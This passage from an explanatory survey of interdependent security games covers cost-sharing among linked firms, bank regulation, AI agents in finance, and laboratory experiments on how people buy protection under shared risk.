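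Whether the firms can agree on who pays depends on what they know. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan call a division of costs *stable* if no group of firms could do better by leaving. They prove that a stable division always exists if firms know only their own costs and assume that any firm outside their agreement is unsafe. In the example, each retailer could pay 18 and the supplier 4. A retailer that left would expect to pay 26, because it would go back to inspecting.

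If costs and actions are public, there may be no stable way to divide the cost. When one retailer leaves, the other still gains by helping to make the supplier safe, since that costs 20 and saves 16 + 5 = 21. The retailer that left can see this, so it stops inspecting and pays only 10. To keep everyone in, the agreement could charge each retailer at most 10 and the supplier at most 5, which would raise at most 25 of the 40 needed.

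Secrecy helps here only because firms assume the worst about everyone outside the agreement. A retailer that thought the supplier was probably safe might leave even if it could not check.

An agreement is also harder to run if firms have to pay others they do no business with. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan therefore design a division that needs payments only between direct partners. Firms that would secure themselves anyway come first, then those that find it worthwhile once the first group is safe, and so on. This resembles a tipping cascade and can stall in the same way. Suppose each firm must pay 20 to secure its own operations and 4 to inspect a partner, and loses 25 if it is unsafe. A firm will then start only if it has at most one unsafe partner. In a star, the outer firms start and the centre follows, but in a ring or a clique no firm starts.

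Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan tested this on 50 networks of real alliances between food manufacturers, using simulated costs. The division existed in 57% of the simulations overall, 74% of those for the most favourable network, a star, and fewer than 5% of those for two cliques of six firms. Because the costs were simulated, the comparison between network shapes is more informative than the overall figure.

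### Regulating linked banks

For banks, protection may mean choosing safer investments. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2025) shows that banks take too much risk because they ignore the other failures that their own would cause.

Suppose two banks each have 100 to invest. A safe asset returns 100, and a risky one returns 150 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The second bank owes 60 to the first, which owes 30 to depositors, and each bankruptcy costs 50. If the second bank puts 60 into the safe asset, it can always pay its debt, and neither bank fails. This reduces its expected return by 12 but saves an expected 20 in bankruptcy costs, 10 at each bank. Even if the second bank counted the full cost of its own failure, it would take the risk, because safety would cost it 12 and save it only 10. Its shareholders have even less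 reason to choose safety, since they do not pay the debts of a failed bank.

A regulator could require the safer investment, but the best rule may treat identical banks differently. Jackson and Pernoud study a group of core banks that all lend to one another and can each survive a limited number of defaults by the others. The regulator may do best to let a few of them invest freely and restrict the rest enough that they would survive if those few failed. A uniform rule would either give up more of the high returns or leave a risk that all the banks fail together. The law might not allow regulators to treat identical banks differently, though Jackson and Pernoud point out that even slight differences, such as size, could provide a basis for doing so.

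Restrictions are most useful when the banks' investments are moderately correlated, because the other banks can absorb the losses if few investments fail at once, and no healthy banks are left to protect from contagion if all of them do. The regulator therefore needs to know how investments move together as well as who owes money to whom.

### AI agents in finance

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies Kunreuther and Heal's externality to financial firms that use AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as making payments. A successful attack on one firm can spread to others. A firm can prevent some attacks by removing an agent's ability to do irreversible damage, such as by withdrawing its permission to make payments.

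In this model, a firm considers the harm that an attack on it does to itself, including harm that spreads to other firms and comes back, but ignores the harm to those other firms. If three firms are linked in a line and each link passes on a quarter of the danger, the formulas imply that the middle firm should invest 50% more than it does in equilibrium, and each end firm a third more. Nagaraj and Lee propose a compulsory minimum investment for each firm, based on how far an attack on it could spread. A supervisor would need a map of the links between firms to calculate these minimums.

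Nagaraj and Lee also argue that coordination can't help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so there is no better equilibrium to tip them into. This follows from their assumption that dangers from different sources simply add up. Kunreuther and Heal found that tipping is impossible in that case. If one attack could make protection against another pointless, firms' choices would again depend on one another. Nagaraj and Lee write that only a compulsory minimum or cutting the links would remove the underinvestment, but in their model a fine equal to the harm done to other firms would work too.

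A compulsory minimum also has to cover the right kind of protection. In another part of the model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that monitoring can detect and attacks that it cannot. If firms spend more on monitoring, the attacker shifts towards the undetectable attacks, which then do more harm. Nagaraj and Lee describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

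## Do people behave as these models predict?

Players who care only about their own expected costs will not pay for protection in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between airlines when screening costs 240. Many people do pay in laboratory versions of this game, but fewer do when losses depend on chance.

In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) had 520 people, most of them students, play in pairs. Protection cost 12 talers, the experiment's currency. In one version, an unprotected player was certain to cause a loss to both, and each player lost 10 talers if one was unprotected and 16 if both were. Going without protection always cost a player less, but both did better if both bought it (12 each) than if neither did (16 each). In the other versions, the chance of an unprotected player causing a loss to both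 was 20%, 40% or 60%, and the experimenters adjusted the loss to keep average costs roughly the same. Each pair played ten rounds before changing partners.

| Chance that an unprotected player causes a loss | Share of decisions to buy protection |
|---|---|
| Certain | 57% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 20% | 26% |

People who play ten rounds with the same partner have a reason to invest that the one-round model leaves out, since the partner may invest in return. When losses were certain, experienced players invested much less in the last two rounds, when they had little left to gain from a partner's goodwill.

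Chance weakened this cooperation because players reacted to luck as well as to each other. Learning that a partner had invested multiplied a typical player's odds of investing in the next round by about 3.9 when losses were certain, but by 2.4 when they were not. If neither player had invested, suffering a loss raised the odds of investing in the next round by 48% compared with avoiding one.

The higher investment at a 60% risk may have another cause. Because the experimenters could not match the average costs exactly, a player whose partner invested saved only 0.6 talers by not investing, compared with 2 at the lower risks. But a player whose partner did not invest saved more by not investing than at the lower risks.

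Real security losses are usually much rarer than these. Someone unprotected against a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of seeing no loss in ten years, so a person who learns from outcomes will usually conclude that protection is unnecessary. Kunreuther and colleagues note that homeowners tend to buy flood or earthquake insurance after a disaster, even when they don't think another has become more likely. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* (2022) uses a game on complete and star networks and likewise links living through the outbreak to more social distancing.

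### Groups and individuals

Many of the players in these models are firms, where several people may decide together. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared individuals with groups of three in another prisoner's dilemma. Protection cost 45. An unprotected player had a 40% chance of losing 100 and a 20% chance of causing the other player to lose 100. A second version replaced these risks with their average costs. The 202 subjects played only one version each, either alone or in a group, and bought protection at these rates:

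| | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Groups of three | 32% | 52% |

Uncertainty made individuals much less cooperative but groups more cooperative. Gong and colleagues suggest that when losses are certain, one member can easily persuade the rest of the group that not investing pays better. When losses are uncertain, members may prefer the safer choice because they fear guilt or blame if a loss occurs. But the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot confirm this explanation. The version with certain losses also had only 22 individuals and 16 groups, and each group was three students who shared a prize equally, which is not much like a firm. Still, the result makes it risky to predict what an airline will do from how individuals behave.

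### Reaching the better equilibrium

In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) found widespread coordination failure when players decided at the same time, even though universal protection was an equilibrium and no player could gain by being the only one to leave it. Players did better when they could choose when to move, which allows an early investor to reassure the others, as in the tipping example. They also did better when each could remove the largest single threat to itself by investing, which fits the theory because such players need less confidence that the others will invest.

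*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) tested 95 students in groups of five or seven. In the basic game, seven players each started a round with 30 cents and could lose 24. An unprotected player had a 40% chance of a loss, minus two percentage points for each other player who bought protection. A player who paid 4 cents for protection had a 38% chance, minus five points for each other buyer. Protection was worth buying only if at least five of the other six players bought it too.

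Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds, roughly the rate expected if players had chosen by coin toss. Unprotected players were about nine percentage points more likely to buy protection after a loss. Whether protection would have been the best response in the previous round had no detectable effect. *Learning in games with risky payoffs* (Shafran, 2012) reports a later experiment in which outcomes mattered more when players also learned what their other option would have earned.

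Groups had trouble reaching an equilibrium partly because players had to weigh a guaranteed cost against a change in risk. When Shafran made both options free and adjusted the risks to keep the expected payoffs the same, groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds. The rate fell to 4% when they returned to the original game.

The stakes were also very small. Even if all six other players bought protection, a player in the basic game gained an average of only 0.8 cents per round by buying it too (2 cents in some sessions with higher stakes). Shafran told players the probabilities but not the expected payoffs, so they may not have noticed such a small gain. Companies with more money at stake and time to calculate could do better.

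Shafran also compared two subsidies. Paying half the cost for everyone raised the share who bought protection by about 26 percentage points. The other subsidy covered the full cost for two of seven players. The experiment represented those two by adjusting the risks that the other five faced. Purchases among the five rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the increase may have been due to chance. Protection gained per dollar was about the same under both subsidies.

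The second subsidy was a weak test of tipping. In this game, protection is worth buying only if at least five other players buy it, so two subsidised players are not a critical coalition. The theory gives no reason to expect them to tip the rest, unless the others already believed that at least three more would buy protection.

### Free-riding on a fixed network

In *Can the decoy effect increase cooperation in networks?*, Cerrone, Feri and colleagues (2025) placed people in fixed networks of six. Protection cost 32 and reduced the buyer's chance of losing 100 by 10, 20 or 30 percentage points if the buyer had one, two or three neighbours respectively. It saved the buyer at most 30 on average, so a risk-neutral person who cared only about their own payoff would never buy it.

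Protection helped only the buyer in one version, while in the other it also helped the rest of the group, especially unprotected neighbours. If nobody else had protection, one purchase saved the group 45 to 85, well above its price. But a neighbour's purchase gave an unprotected player some of the benefit of buying, so choices were strategic substitutes.

| | Protection helps only the buyer | Protection also helps others |
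|---|---|---|
| First ten rounds of a session | 46% bought | 46% bought |
| Last ten rounds of a session | 63% bought | 46% bought |

Each person played one version in the first half and the other in the second. In the first row, people without earlier experience bought protection equally often in both versions, so there is no sign of free-riding. The gap in the second row could mean that people free-ride once they understand the game, or that playing the network version first made them more willing to buy protection when only they benefited.

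In both versions, people bought a lot of protection, although the model predicts that risk-neutral people would buy none. Concern for others cannot explain purchases that helped only the buyer, but dislike of risk or confusion could explain some of them. When Cerrone and colleagues added a second kind of protection that cost more and worked less well, people chose it 9% of the time in the network version. Adding it reduced the share who bought nothing from 54% to 46% but did not increase purchases of the better protection.

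People with more neighbours bought protection more often. This agrees with the earlier result that complete protection is worth most to players with many links, but the experimenters had directly given these people a larger benefit. The pattern shows that people respond to that benefit, but it doesn't show that they can work out their exposure from a network.

### Building a network in a courtyard

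Goyal and colleagues tested their game of links and immunisation on 118 students in a network science course. A link cost 5, immunisation cost 20, and the attacker would strike the largest vulnerable region. Each student's grade for the assignment equalled their payoff in the game.

The students attended a lecture on the rules and had two days to think. They then met in a courtyard for a single session of about 30 minutes, where they could talk quietly to people standing nearby. They could make promises, but these were not binding. Each student wrote down which links to buy and whether to immunise, and could not change these choices after handing in the sheet.

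Most of the resulting network consisted of two large immunised hubs, linked to each other, and many students who had each bought one link to a hub. There was also a smaller third hub. The two largest vulnerable regions had three students each, and each region had a 50% chance of being attacked. To measure how far the network was from equilibrium, Goyal and colleagues ran their simulation again, starting from this network. It reached equilibrium after four rounds, and only 15 of the 118 players had changed anything.

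The students did well to avoid the worst outcome, a network with no links, which is also an equilibrium at these prices. But unlike players in the formal game, they could talk to each other, and many had arrived with a plan for the whole class. Goyal and colleagues had also chosen prices at which their simulations usually produced well-connected networks. From one session, we can't tell how often other classes would succeed or what would happen if students couldn't talk.

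Self-interest could explain why the hubs immunised once others had linked to them, but not why anyone volunteered to be a hub. A hub that immunised and bought no links would score 15 points less than a surviving student who bought one link and reached the same number of people. One hub said she accepted the lower score so that everyone else could score more. The other expected grading on a curve and hoped to leave many students outside his network, so that his own score would still look decent. The two hubs even bought two links to each other, the second "for diplomatic reasons". Some students trusted the first hub because she had marked in pen that she would immunise.

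One student missed the plan, linked to three others and did not immunise, assuming that one of them would. These choices created one of the two regions open to attack.

### When people misjudge probabilities

People may also misjudge probabilities that they have been told. Hota and Sundaram's *Interdependent security games on networks under behavioral probability weighting* (2018) replaces true probabilities with the ones people seem to act on. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) uses a common formula for this, which is due to Prelec:

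*w*(*p*) = exp[−(−ln *p*)^α]

Here *p* is the true probability, *w*(*p*) is the weight a person gives it, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, people judge probabilities correctly. If α is less than 1, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

Suppose the two airlines with a direct risk of 0.2, a transfer risk of 0.1 and a loss of 1,000 each weight their total chance of losing a plane. Screening reduces this chance from 20% to zero if the other airline screens, and from 28% to 10% if it does not. With α = 0.5, the formula turns 10%, 20% and 28% into about 22%, 28% and 32%. Screening is therefore worth 281 if the other airline screens, but only 104 if it does not.

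| α | Value of screening if the other screens | Value if the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 200 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 231 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 281 | 104 |

Two equilibria exist over a much wider range of screening costs when the airlines misjudge probabilities, because they overvalue eliminating a risk and undervalue reducing it. This can help or harm them. At a cost of 240, airlines that judge probabilities correctly face a prisoner's dilemma, but with α = 0.5 they can sustain an equilibrium in which both screen. At a cost of 150, airlines that judge probabilities correctly always both screen, but with α = 0.5 they may get stuck in an equilibrium in which neither does.

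The effect on rare events is even larger. At the realistic bombing risks used earlier, two in a million and one in a million, another airline's neglect hardly affected the value of screening. Such neglect would remove about 85% of that value if α = 0.5, so coordination failure could become a serious problem. But the same formula implies that an airline would pay about $27 million per trip to remove a risk that costs it $2,000 on average, so it does not describe well how airlines treat such risks.

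The formula also doesn't explain why people bought so much protection in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. The risks in that experiment were between 40% and 70%, and protection only reduced them. With α = 0.5, the average savings of 10, 20 and 30 would seem like only about 5, 10 and 17, so people would have even less reason to pay 32.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's 1998 study of LoJack, a hidden system for recovering stolen cars, offers evidence from real purchases. Thieves cannot tell which cars have LoJack, so it cannot divert them to other cars. Kunreuther and Heal cite the study as showing that such hidden protection benefits other people too, and that owners therefore buy too little of it.

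The conclusion that owners buy too few devices is reasonable even though each car either has one or does not. Among many owners with different cars, some will find the device almost worth buying. If one of them bought it, the benefit to others would exceed the owner's small loss.

But evidence of an externality does not show that owners have reached the equilibrium the models predict. If hidden devices reduce theft everywhere, they should be strategic substitutes, meaning that owners become less willing to buy one as more of their neighbours do. Testing this would require data on how both thefts and purchases respond to other people's purchases.

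The same problem arises with vaccination. A vaccine may protect people who have not had it, but this does not show that they went without it because others were vaccinated. They may have worried about side effects or found it hard to get an appointment.

A correlation between firms' cyber-security spending could also be misleading. Two trading partners might both spend more because each one's protection makes the other's more valuable, or because both have just read about the same attack. Kearns and Ortiz's airline study used real bookings but simulated the airlines' decisions, so it doesn't show whether airlines behave as the models predict.

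A better test would use a rule that forces some firms to buy protection but leaves their partners free to choose. The partners should spend more than similar firms with no regulated partners if protection choices are complements, and less if they are substitutes.
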